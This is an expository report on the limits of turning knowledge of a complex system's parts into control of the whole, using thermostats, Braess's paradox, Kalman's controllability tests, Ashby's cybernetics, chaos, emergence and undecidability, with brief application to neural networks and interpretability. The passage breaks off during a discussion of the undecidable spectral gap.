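# Why understanding the parts of a very complex system may not give control of the whole

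## Understanding, predicting and controlling: what the words mean

A complex system is a collection of many components that act on one another, such as a nervous system, a road network, an economy or a large artificial neural network. Scientists usually study such systems by taking them apart. This method reflects an old expectation from engineering that anyone who understands the parts of a machine can control the whole. The expectation mostly holds for a pump or a clock but often fails for complex systems. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers in cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and animals), mathematics, neuroscience and artificial intelligence have found several quite different reasons for this failure. The problem now matters in practice because companies sell the use of neural networks whose behaviour their engineers only partly control, even though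 those engineers can read every number inside the networks.

In this report, a component is any part of a system that someone can describe separately, such as a neuron or a stretch of road. Its local behaviour is what it does given its immediate inputs. Global behaviour is what the whole system does over the range of situations and times that matter. "Understanding" and "control" are harder to define because each has several everyday meanings.

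### Four abilities

A biologist may be able to explain the components of a lake by describing how every species in it feeds and breeds. Predicting how many trout the lake will hold in five years also depends on how all those species affect one another. Changing the lake once is easy, and someone who knows no biology can do it by adding pike. Controlling the trout population means keeping it between a chosen minimum and maximum year after year, through droughts and disease. Control is the hardest of these to be sure of, because no single success proves it.

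Explaining a system's components, predicting its global behaviour, changing it once, and keeping it within bounds over time are four different abilities. Control here means the ability to bring a system to a chosen behaviour and hold it there by acting on it, so a one-off change such as the bucket of pike is not control.

The research literature often links these abilities. In their review *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, Liu and Barabási (2016) call the ability to control a complex system a reflection of our ultimate understanding of it. They say control typically requires an accurate map of the interactions, a quantitative law for how each component changes over time, and some means of influencing a selected subset of the components. On this view, control is the most advanced of these abilities and builds on knowledge of the parts.

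Mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, joins these ideas differently. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals, such as more precise control. This definition is useful because a pleasing story about what a component does isn't enough to count as understanding. But it also makes the link between understanding and these abilities true by definition, when it should be tested by experiment. If a researcher traced every mechanism in a network and still could neither predict nor steer it, the definition would imply that she hadn't understood it, which would obscure the gap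 between knowing the mechanisms and being able to predict or control the network. Sharkey and colleagues later list monitoring, modifying and predicting as separate goals, which is more useful.

### Control with little understanding

The household thermostat is a familiar counterexample to the staircase picture. NetLogo's *Thermostat*, a teaching simulation, describes a simple thermostat whose only rule is to switch the heater on when the room falls below the chosen temperature and off when the room reaches it. According to the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*, almost all domestic thermostats work in this on-off way, but they switch on and off at slightly different temperatures so that small random changes in the reading do not keep switching the heater.

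The thermostat contains no information about the walls, the windows, the weather or the number of people in the room. If someone opens a window in January, the temperature drops, the heater comes on, and the room warms again. This works through feedback, which Liu and Barabási describe as applying the difference between the actual and the desired output to the system's input. Because the thermostat responds to the error itself, it doesn't need to identify the cause. Feedback kept machines steady long before anyone had a theory of it. Liu and Barabási trace the centrifugal governor, a pair of spinning balls that fly outward as a shaft speeds up and thereby slow it down, to windmills of the seventeenth century. Millers had used it for well over a century by 1868, when James Maxwell published the first definitive mathematics of the version on James Watt's steam engine.

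Using a thermostat still takes some understanding. Whoever installs it has to know that the heater warms the room, because the same rule wired to a cooler would drive the temperature the wrong way. If the heater is too weak and the insulation too poor, no switch can bring the room to the chosen temperature. Heat also takes time to reach the thermometer, so the heater keeps running after it has produced enough, and the room overshoots. NetLogo suggests a program that switches the heater *before* the temperature reaches the target, which requires a rough forecast of the room's temperature. Knowledge therefore improves control here, but crude control takes little knowledge because the householder cares about only one quantity, a thermometer measures it, and the heater pushes it in a known direction.

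### Braess's paradox

The opposite case is a system in which everyone knows everything about the components, and the obvious improvement makes the system work worse. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described one in 1968. Tittel's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* works through the version with the roundest numbers.

Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination by one of two routes. The northern route is a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the southern route is a wide road followed by a narrow one. A wide road takes 45 minutes however many cars use it. The time on a narrow road, in minutes, is the number of cars on it divided by 100. The drivers split evenly, 2,000 to each route, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. No driver gains by switching, because one more car on the other narrow road would make that driver's trip 65.01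 minutes.

Now the city builds a link, so short and fast that it takes no time at all, from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern narrow road. A driver can now take both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. The first to try it needs 20 + 0 + 20.01 = 40.01 minutes, a saving of almost 25. Others follow. Suppose *x* drivers use the link while the rest still split evenly between the old routes. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 + *x*/2 cars, so that

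- a trip over the link takes 40 + *x*/100 minutes, and
- a trip by either old route takes 65 + *x*/200 minutes.

When 2,500 drivers use the link, their trip takes 65 minutes, the same as before the city built it. They do not switch back, because the old routes now take 77.5 minutes. The link is faster than the old routes however many drivers use it, so drivers keep switching until all 4,000 use it and the trip takes 80 minutes. A driver who returned to an old route would need 85 minutes. All the drivers have chosen the fastest route available, but their trip takes 15 minutes longer than it did before the link was built.

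Every fact about the components was available in this example. The mistake was to judge the link by its local behaviour (it is fast and free) and ignore how 4,000 people would change their routes in response. The result can be worked out with pencil and paper. As the Gunawardena Lab, a systems-biology group, points out, it is counterintuitive but not a true paradox.

The pencil calculation also shows that the link's effect depends on the number of drivers. With 2,000 drivers, the link cuts the trip from 55 minutes to 40. With 10,000, nobody uses it, so it does no harm. It slows everyone down only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. An engineer who tested it on a quiet Sunday would therefore have good evidence for the false conclusion that it also helps on busier days. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, report the same pattern for Braess's own example, in which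 the link raises travel cost from 83 to 92 at a demand of six vehicles per unit of time. The link does harm there only when demand is between about 2.58 and 8.89.

Nagurney and Nagurney also collect cases from real cities. Stuttgart added a street to relieve its centre, but congestion grew, and traffic improved after the authorities closed the street. New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and the expected traffic jam did not occur. Traffic in Seoul flowed better after the city closed one of its three main tunnels in 1999. These cases are suggestive at best because, as Nagurney and Nagurney concede, it is hard to hold demand steady or measure travel times on real roads, and many of the accounts come from the popular press.

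A planner who has done the sums can repair the damage without demolishing anything. The best possible pattern sends 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each old route, for an average of about 64.7 minutes, slightly better than the original 65. Without tolls, drivers will not stay in that pattern, because the 500 take 45 minutes and the others 67.5. Nagurney and Nagurney give the rule for tolls that maintain it: charge each driver for the delay that he or she adds to everyone else's trip. Here that means a toll on each narrow road that drivers value at 22.5 minutes. Travel time plus toll is then equal on all three routes, and drivers who think only of themselves settle into the best pattern. In this small example the same toll happens to give the best pattern at any level of traffic, so it keeps the system within bounds as conditions change, which the link could not do.

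### Not yet derived, and not derivable in practice

In the example of Braess's roads, the global behaviour followed from known facts by a short calculation that the imaginary city had not done. We can call such behaviour *not yet derived*. Doing the calculation is enough to predict it, so the example does not show that wholes are mysterious.

Larger networks bring in a different kind of obstacle. Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, a survey by a computer scientist, explains that the pattern into which self-interested drivers settle is the minimum of a certain bowl-shaped function, and computers can find such minima efficiently even for big road maps. Prediction therefore survives the move from four junctions to a city. Choosing the best intervention does not. Suppose the planner wants to know which roads to close. She could compute the traffic for every possible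 set of closures, but 100 roads allow more than 10^30 sets. Nor can she count on a shortcut. Take the simplest class of networks, with one origin, one destination and travel times that rise in a straight line with traffic. Closing roads there can never cut travel time by more than a factor of 4/3, and Roughgarden reports a proof that no efficient method can guarantee to come closer to the best choice than that same factor, which is what the planner gets by closing nothing. (The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists accept, according to which a large family of hard-looking problems really is hard.)

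This is a case of *not derivable in practice*. The answer follows from the known facts, but every known way of deriving it takes too long. Chaotic systems present a different version of the obstacle. Tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so a forecast would need more precise measurements than any instrument can make.

The result concerns the worst case, and the best closures may be far easier to find for a particular city's roads. A guarantee about the whole network is also sometimes easier to get than a full solution. The 4/3 limit holds for every network in the class, so a planner who cannot find the best closures still knows the most she could be losing.

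### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a long piece of arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces any negative value with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 1.5 and −0.5, the sum is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the neuron passes on 1.5. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has billions of weights. It takes in text cut into short pieces called tokens and produces a score for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

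A network's weights stay the same from one input to the next, while its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input, change. If a layer produces 1,000 activations, they can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies, such as tone from hostile to friendly. A feature is a property of the input or task that the network represents internally, often as a direction.

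Researchers resort to directions because the visible parts of a neural network are poor units of explanation. Sharkey and colleagues recount that early researchers studied single neurons, hoping each would represent one thing, but found that a single neuron seems to respond to several unrelated kinds of feature. Attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information between positions in the text, have the same problem. The components of a road network are already marked on the map, but researchers have not settled which components of a neural network to explain.

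Training sets a network's weights automatically, starting from random values. A program compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all the changes, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished network on a smaller set of examples. Developers need only design this process, and Sharkey and colleagues observe that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Like a thermostat, training responds to a measured error and doesn't require anyone to understand how the system works inside. It also depends on a gauge, as a thermostat does, because it corrects the errors that someone has found a way to measure, on the examples that someone has supplied.

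This is why people can inspect every number in a network without finding its behaviour written down anywhere. No entry in the file of weights records that the model will refuse a certain request or get a certain sum wrong. Its response to an input results from the weights acting together on that input, and the way to find out what it will do is to run the calculation. This is easy for one input, and the answer is exact apart from any randomness the software adds in picking tokens. Establishing how the network behaves across all inputs is much harder, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different inputs just 100 tokens long. Testing covers a tiny fraction of them, so any claim about the rest has to rely on regularities in the tested behaviour or in the mechanisms inside the network. Nobody has settled whether such regularities are strong enough to support the claim, or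 whether people could find them with a feasible amount of work. The behaviour of these networks may simply not have been derived yet, or it may be impossible to derive in practice, and the answer could differ from one behaviour to another.

Someone who starts with a complete description of the components must still work out how they interact and what the whole will do. She must then find a change that would have the effect she wants, and be able to make it without upsetting something else. The effect must also last while the inputs, the surroundings and perhaps the system itself keep changing. In Braess's city, the interactions were not worked out because nobody had done the calculation. The planner with 100 roads can work out the interactions but doesn't have enough computing time to choose a change. The thermostat's owner skips most of the steps and still controls the temperature. It is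 therefore more useful to ask which steps between knowing the parts and controlling the whole can fail, and why, than to ask whether understanding gives control.

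## When a known system can be steered: cybernetics and control theory, 1956 to 1976

An engineer can know every component of a system and every interaction between them and still be unable to steer it. Since 1960, engineers have been able to test for this with a short calculation developed by Rudolf Kalman. His work shaped much of modern control theory, the mathematics of steering systems.

### State, input and output

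In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Kalman described a system by three sets of numbers. The inputs are the quantities someone can change, such as the position of a car's accelerator. The outputs are the quantities someone can measure directly, such as the speed on the speedometer. The state is the smallest set of numbers one must know now to predict the system's later behaviour under given inputs.

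Kalman worked mainly with linear systems, in which effects add up and doubling a cause doubles its effect. Such a system follows two equations:

- dx/dt = Ax + Bu
- y = Cx

Here x is the list of state variables, u is the input and y is the output. A, B and C are matrices (tables of numbers). A describes how the state variables affect themselves and one another, B describes which of them the input acts on, and C describes which of them appear in the output.

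A system is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. In a linear system with n state variables and one input, the column B gives the direction in which the input pushes the state, and AB gives the direction in which the system's own dynamics, described by the matrix A, then carry that push. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix with columns B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B has rank n, meaning that no column is a sum of multiples of the others. These directions then span the whole space of states, so the input can reach every part of it.

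A system is observable if someone can work out its state from its outputs. The test is the same as for controllability, but with the rows C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ in place of the columns. C represents the information in the current output, and CA represents the information added by the output's rate of change.

### A system that its engineer can know but not steer

Take two state variables, and let A have 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let B = (1, 0) and C = (1, 1). Written out, the system is

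- dx₁/dt = x₁ + u
- dx₂/dt = 2x₂
- y = x₁ + x₂

Both variables grow when left alone. The input acts only on x₁, and the output is the sum of both variables. Multiplying B by A gives (1, 0) again, so the matrix [B, AB] has two identical columns and rank 1. Controllability requires rank 2, so the system is not controllable. Multiplying C by A gives (1, 2), which is not a multiple of (1, 1), so the matrix with rows C and CA has rank 2 and the system is observable.

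The engineer can recover the state with school algebra. Suppose the input is off and the output reads 5 and is rising at 7 per second. Then x₁ + x₂ = 5 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 7, so x₂ = 2 and x₁ = 3. She can then calculate the future of both variables under any input. She can also make x₁ decay instead of grow by setting u = −3x₁. But no input affects x₂. If it starts at 0.001, it will reach 22 after five seconds. She can therefore explain the system completely, predict it exactly and change it, but she cannot keep it within bounds.

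x₂ cannot be controlled because no input ever affects it. Its growth alone would not prevent control. A stick balanced on a palm is also unstable, but Liu and Barabási show that near the vertical it passes the controllability test with the hand's position as its only input.

Anyone who watches only the output could miss the failure. The engineer can hold the sum at zero by driving x₁ towards minus x₂, while the two variables keep growing in opposite directions. The input she needs grows with them until a motor or heater reaches its limit. Kalman similarly warned that a control law may make a chosen measure of error vanish at every sampling moment and still leave the system unstable.

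If the roles are exchanged, so that B = (1, 1) and C = (1, 0), then AB is (1, 2) and the controllability matrix has rank 2. CA is (1, 0), the same as C, so the observability matrix has rank 1. The input can now bring both variables to any chosen values, but the output shows only x₁, which does not depend on x₂. An engineer who knew the starting state exactly could calculate an input that brings everything to zero. If her figure for x₂ were wrong by 0.001, the discrepancy would grow to 22 in five seconds, and she could not correct it by feedback because it would not appear in any reading. Gilbert (1963) made the general point that a system that is not observable has modes of behaviour that nobody can determine from its outputs.

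Controllability also depends on how components are connected. If one valve feeds the radiators in two identical rooms, each room is controllable on its own, but the two together are not. Any difference between their temperatures dies away at its own pace whatever the valve does, so nobody can hold one room at 18 degrees and the other at 22. In Kalman's abstract version, two identical parts in parallel, driven by one input, are not controllable however strongly the input acts on each.

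Experiments from outside a system are limited too. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that every linear system divides into four parts, according to whether the input affects them (controllable) and whether they affect the output (observable). If the system starts at rest, its response to inputs reveals only the part that is both controllable and observable. One of his examples is a circuit with an inductor and a capacitor matched so that their effects cancel. If the circuit starts at rest, the current is proportional to the voltage, as if the circuit were a single resistor, and no test at its terminals would reveal the other components.

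A system can fail the rank test because of a variable that doesn't need steering. If the second entry of A were −2 instead of 2, the system would still fail, but x₂ would fade by itself. The test also assumes unlimited inputs, so passing it does not guarantee control in practice. If u must stay between −1 and 1, x₁ can return to zero from 0.9, but from 1.1 it grows even against the strongest allowed input. Kalman's tests also assume that the system's rules are linear and already known. He noted in 1960 that only fragmentary results existed for nonlinear systems, and researchers applied the tests to large networks only decades later.

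### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Even when an input reaches the right variable, a regulator may have too few different actions to cope with what happens. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, stated this precisely in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. In his version, a disturbance occurs, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. Suppose the weather would shift a room's temperature by one of four amounts, and the regulator can either heat or cool the room by 2 degrees. The last two columns show how far the room ends up from its target.

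| Shift from the weather | Outcome if the regulator heats | Outcome if the regulator cools |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | −5 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 |
| +1 | +3 | −1 |
| +3 | +5 | +1 |

The best policy is to heat in the two colder cases and cool in the two warmer ones, which leaves two outcomes, −1 and +1. No policy can leave only one, because the outcomes within each column all differ. Each response can therefore bring only one disturbance to a given outcome, so bringing all four disturbances to the same outcome would take four responses. In any table with no repeated outcome within a column, the number of outcomes a policy leaves is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby summed this up as "only variety can destroy variety" and called it the law of requisite variety.

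The law also has a form for unequal probabilities. Entropy, written H and measured in bits, is a measure of how unpredictable something is: two equally likely cases have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. Anyone who knows the response and the outcome in the table can work out the disturbance, so the response and outcome together must carry at least as much information as the disturbance does. Therefore

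H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response).

If the four kinds of weather are equally likely, this gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is what the best policy achieves.

A household thermostat can cope with many kinds of weather using only two responses, on and off, without breaking the law of requisite variety. It acts repeatedly, and ten on-off decisions in a row allow 1,024 different responses. Its owner also accepts a range of temperatures, so it needs fewer responses.

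Having enough responses is necessary for control but not sufficient, because the law concerns only the number of different outcomes, not whether they are wanted. If the regulator has four responses, which heat the room by 2, 4, 6 or 8 degrees, it can cancel all variation, but only by holding the room exactly 5 degrees too warm.

### The good regulator theorem

Fourteen years later, Ashby and the information engineer Roger Conant went much further, arguing in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) that regulating a system requires building a model of it. People had treated modelling as one option among several. Conant and Ashby thought the result gave brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain that keeps its owner alive is a regulator.

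Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that each state of the system has a fixed probability, and that the system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. It defines the best regulators as those that make the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Suppose such a regulator sometimes gave two different responses to the same state, and these led to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been one of the best. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can keep any one of them and drop the others without raising the entropy. The result is a rule that assigns a single response to each state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

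The argument is sound, but the title goes far beyond it. The proof does not cover *every* good regulator. Suppose the room in the table had two identical air conditioners, and the regulator tossed a coin to decide which one to use. It would regulate as well as before, but the weather would no longer determine its choice. Conant and Ashby concede this and call such regulators "unnecessarily complex".

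"Good" also has a narrow meaning. A regulator that reliably keeps the room 5 degrees too warm counts as perfect, because its outcome entropy is zero. The theorem may not apply to a thermostat that lets the temperature vary by a degree.

The proof gives the least support to the word "model". The abstract calls the regulator isomorphic with the system, which would normally mean a one-to-one match, but the proof establishes only a rule that assigns a response to each state of the system. In the heating example, that rule groups four kinds of weather into two and contains no information about what the weather will do next. If the same response works best in every state, a regulator that always gives that response also satisfies the theorem. The proof also doesn't explain how a regulator finds out which state the system is in.

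Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) make the first of these objections in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, and credit blog posts by John Baez in 2016 and John Wentworth in 2021 with noting the problem earlier. The slogan is still in use despite the criticism. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) presents Conant and Ashby's idea as the claim that every good regulator must *contain* a good approximation of its system. The 1970 proof concerns only the pattern of the regulator's responses, not what is inside it.

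### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby called regulation by error, as in a thermostat, "primitive" because the regulator can respond only after an error has occurred. As an example of better regulation, they described a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its nervous system senses the cold at the skin and acts before the brain cools, so the brain's temperature rises without falling first. Control engineers, however, had found that feedback from errors could work very well if the controller contained one more component.

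Suppose a room loses heat at a steady 6 units an hour, and its heater supplies 2 units an hour for every degree below the target. The room settles 3 degrees too cold, because the heater would supply nothing at the target itself. A heater ten times as responsive still leaves the room 0.3 degrees too cold. An integrator can remove this error by keeping a running total of it and supplying extra heat in proportion to that total. The total climbs while the room is too cold, and once the room settles at the target, it stays at the value that supplies exactly 6 units. If the loss rises to 9 units, the total climbs until it supplies 9. The integrator contains a very small model of the outside world, because its total, like the heat loss, stays constant when nothing disturbs it. If the heat loss rose and fell in a daily wave, the integrator would leave an error, and the controller would need a component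 that oscillates by itself with the same period.

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that a linear regulator can keep working when the system's parameters change slightly only if it uses feedback of the regulated quantity and contains, inside the feedback loop, a model of the dynamics of the outside signals it has to follow or resist. They returned to the principle in *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976), and Wonham extended it to abstract machines in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (1976).

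Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version that uses only sets and functions. It assumes that the whole system settles down, that regulation becomes perfect, and that the controller receives outside information only through the error. Once regulation is perfect the error is zero, so the controller receives nothing. Yet it must go on producing the right signal to match a changing outside source. It can do so only if its own dynamics copy those of the source. (A further condition ensures that the controller's state distinguishes the source's states, so that the copy is complete.)

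This principle has firmer support than the good regulator slogan. It requires a model of the source of the disturbances and targets, whereas Conant and Ashby required a model of the system being regulated. An internal model does not guarantee success, because the loop must also be stable. In a worked example from Purdue University, the loop is unstable, and the swings in the error double in size about every 7 units of time.

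Later work has tried to define "model" more precisely in these results. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examined the assumptions behind the abstract version and found one "rather difficult to motivate". They define a model as a simplified copy whose states change in step with those of the original. Their definition allows trivial cases, in which the copied part runs independently of everything else and so provides no knowledge of it.

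Virgo and colleagues instead repaired the good regulator theorem. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in this set. They prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new readings. This result covers every good regulator, but the model is now something that an observer attributes to the agent, and it may be trivial. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and so a "belief" that never changes. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must begin by building a model.

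### Models in controllers and understanding in people

When the controller is a person, the model and the understanding coincide. Wonham quotes the Mississippi pilot who taught the young Mark Twain to steer by the shape of the river in his head, whatever the river in front of him looked like. An integrator also has a model of the outside world, a single stored number, but the householder who benefits from this model need not know that it exists. Even the builder may not have put it there on purpose. Conant and Ashby allowed that a model might have "simply developed as the regulator was improved". Training a neural network could produce internal models in the same way.

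Designing a controller still requires some knowledge. With the thermostat, somebody had to expect steady heat losses and check that the loop was stable. That meant understanding the disturbances and the loop as a whole, but not how each component works.

The engineer with the two-variable system has the opposite problem. She knows A, B and C exactly, and studying them further would not let her control x₂. She can fix this by rebuilding the system so that the input acts on both variables. B then becomes (1, 1), the rank rises to 2, and she can steer the whole state while still observing all of it. The dynamics in A are unchanged, and she has learned nothing new about them. Knowing A and B did help her find the remedy, because without them she could not have told that x₂ was uncontrollable until it had already grown. Researchers who read and steer language models face a similar question about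 whether they can use the signals they read to change behaviour.

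## Known rules and unpredictable wholes, 1963 to 2015

The engineer with the two-variable system could forecast x₂ exactly but could not steer it. In other systems, people know every rule and still cannot predict what the system will do. Small measurement errors may grow until a forecast is worthless. A system may have so many parts that knowing the laws for each part barely helps people work out what to look for in the whole. Or the calculation may take too long to finish. Critics of mechanistic interpretability later raised all of these obstacles, but physicists have also shown that a system can be unpredictable and still controllable.

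### Chaos

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied a drastically simplified model of a fluid heated from below. Three numbers describe its state. X is the strength of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z measures how far the temperature departs from an even decrease with height. They change according to three equations:

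- dX/dt = −10X + 10Y
- dY/dt = −XZ + 28X − Y
- dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

The equations contain no randomness, and their only nonlinear terms are the products XZ and XY. Lorenz solved them on a computer that took about a second per step. For about 1,650 steps, the circulation swung back and forth around a steady value, a little further each time. Then it began to reverse direction at irregular intervals.

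Lorenz also proved that the motion of any system is unstable if its state stays within bounds but never settles into a repeating pattern, with one exception that he thought unrealistic for fluids. In an unstable system, two states that no instrument could tell apart will eventually lead to quite different ones. Since every measurement contains some error, he concluded that an acceptable forecast of the distant future may well be impossible. This sensitivity to the starting state is now usually called chaos, a word Lorenz did not use, according to the Science News article *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*.

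The motion was irregular, but each peak of Z almost exactly determined the next one. If we rescale the peaks to lie between 0 and 1, a peak M below one half leads to roughly 2M, and a higher peak leads to roughly 2 − 2M. An error in M therefore doubles from one peak to the next, so even perfect knowledge of the equations does not make long forecasts possible. Short forecasts do not require the equations at all, and Lorenz remarked that someone who knew nothing about them could use a graph of past peaks to forecast future ones.

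Setting x = sin²(90° × M) turns this rule into x → 4x(1 − x), a form of the logistic map, the standard simple example of chaos. An error in x shrinks when x is near 0.5 and almost quadruples when x is near 0 or 1. Over a long run, it doubles on average at each step. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore grows to about 10⁻¹⁰ × 2³³ ≈ 0.86 after 33 steps, nearly the whole range of x. A measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten steps.

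The calculation is easy. If x = sin²a, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²a cos²a = sin²2a, so each step doubles the angle and the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿa). Anyone can use this formula to jump straight to step 1,000, but they would first have to measure the starting angle to about 300 decimal places.

The map's long-run statistics are also easy to predict. From almost any starting value, x spends about 20% of a long run below 0.1 and averages 0.5. Lorenz observed that turbulent fluids also often have regular statistics, although their detailed patterns are irregular. This regularity is little help to weather forecasters because they have to predict particular storms.

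### Scale and levels of description

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that a few simple laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from them. He attributed the difficulty to size.

One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. According to quantum mechanics, a molecule in a stationary state must be as symmetrical as the laws that govern it, and a pyramid pointing one way is less symmetrical than that. The nitrogen atom passes through the hydrogens and back again about 30 billion times a second, and the stationary state is an equal mixture of the two pyramids. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, turns inside out at a tenth of that rate. In theory, phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, must also turn inside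 out, but nobody had observed it doing so at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules have about 40 atoms, and those that living things make all spiral in the same direction and never reverse.

The laws are the same for all these molecules, but a chemist who works on sugar has to ignore the symmetry and treat the direction of the spiral as a fact. Much larger collections of atoms, such as crystals, change abruptly from one state to another. Anderson pointed out that these changes are perfectly sharp only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many particles. Someone who knew only how three or four particles behave would have no reason to look for these abrupt changes.

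Emergence is behaviour of a whole that is not apparent from its parts taken separately. *Fifty years of ‘More is different’* (2022), in which eight scientists describe examples from their own fields, credits Anderson with crystallising the idea. It also attributes to him the view that we cannot infer chemistry from physics. His examples support a weaker claim, that behaviour can remain underived for years after the laws needed to explain it are known. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, for 30 years before they explained it. They lacked a concept, and they knew there was something to explain only because experimenters had already observed superconductivity.

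Anderson expected building up from the laws to be "all but impossible" in general, but he thought analysis in the other direction could be very fruitful. For instance, once physicists understood superconductivity, Brian Josephson could predict a new effect in superconductors, and the effect greatly improved the accuracy of electromagnetic measurements.

Ten years earlier, Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, had described systems in which knowing the parts does explain much of the whole. Simon, who studied organisations and human decisions, agreed that inferring the properties of a complex system from those of its parts is "not a trivial matter". But in many such systems the parts form clusters, with strong interactions within clusters and weak ones between them. He called these systems nearly decomposable.

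Suppose a thick wall separates two rooms, and a thin partition divides each room into two cubicles. Heat passes through the partitions 100 times as readily as through the wall. If a temperature difference between the two cubicles in a room halves in 20 minutes, a difference between the rooms will take about 33 hours to halve. An engineer can therefore study each room separately over a single afternoon, and she needs only one temperature for each room to study them over a week.

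Simon expected many natural systems to consist of clusters within clusters, and he explained why with a story about two watchmakers. Each watch has 1,000 parts. Tempus builds his in one piece, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten larger units, so he loses only a few minutes' work when interrupted. If each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted while adding a part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon warned against taking this number seriously, because the assumptions behind it are unrealistic. By the same reasoning, evolution should reach complex forms much sooner if stable intermediate forms exist. The story explains only why stable units should be common, and a stable unit may still interact strongly with its neighbours.

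The essay *Simon on complexity* (2013) also objects that nonlinearity is a problem for near-decomposability. The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), illustrates the problem. If two copies are linked so weakly that each moves the other by only 10⁻¹⁰ at every step, then after about 33 steps neither is anywhere near the path it would have followed alone. But the link should barely affect how often each copy falls below 0.1. An investigator may therefore be able to ignore a weak link when predicting averages, but not when predicting a particular future state.

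### Irreducible and undecidable systems

The starting state of a cellular automaton can be known exactly. The simplest kind consists of a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a rule that determines each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. A cell and its neighbours can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Under rule 110, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. Otherwise it becomes 0.

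Stephen Wolfram studied these automata in the 1980s and proposed that many of them are computationally irreducible, which means that no method finds their future state faster than running them step by step. They would have no counterpart to the formula that jumps to step 1,000 of the logistic map. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, report that Wolfram traced our difficulty in modelling complex systems to irreducible processes in nature. His claim that most of the complicated-looking automata are irreducible was a hypothesis based on numerical experiments. The case for rule 110 is stronger, because it has been proved that the rule can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row. A general shortcut for rule 110 would therefore speed up every computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of no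 other rule among the 256 with a proof of irreducibility. Even under rule 110, some starting rows are easy to predict, such as a row of zeros, which never changes.

Cristopher Moore found a stronger kind of unpredictability in 1990, in *Unpredictability and undecidability in dynamical systems*. He showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no method can tell, for every program and input, whether the computer will ever stop. Many questions about where Moore's particle will eventually go are undecidable for the same reason, even for someone who knows its exact starting position and speed.

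Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, extended this kind of result to a central question in the physics of materials. The spectral gap is the difference between a quantum system's lowest possible energy and the next lowest. It determines much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures. Cubitt and his co-authors considered square grids of identical particles that interact only with their nearest neighbours, so three finite tables of numbers describe all the interactions. They asked whether the gap stays above some fixed size as the grid grows without limit, or whether the possible energies merge into a continuous band.

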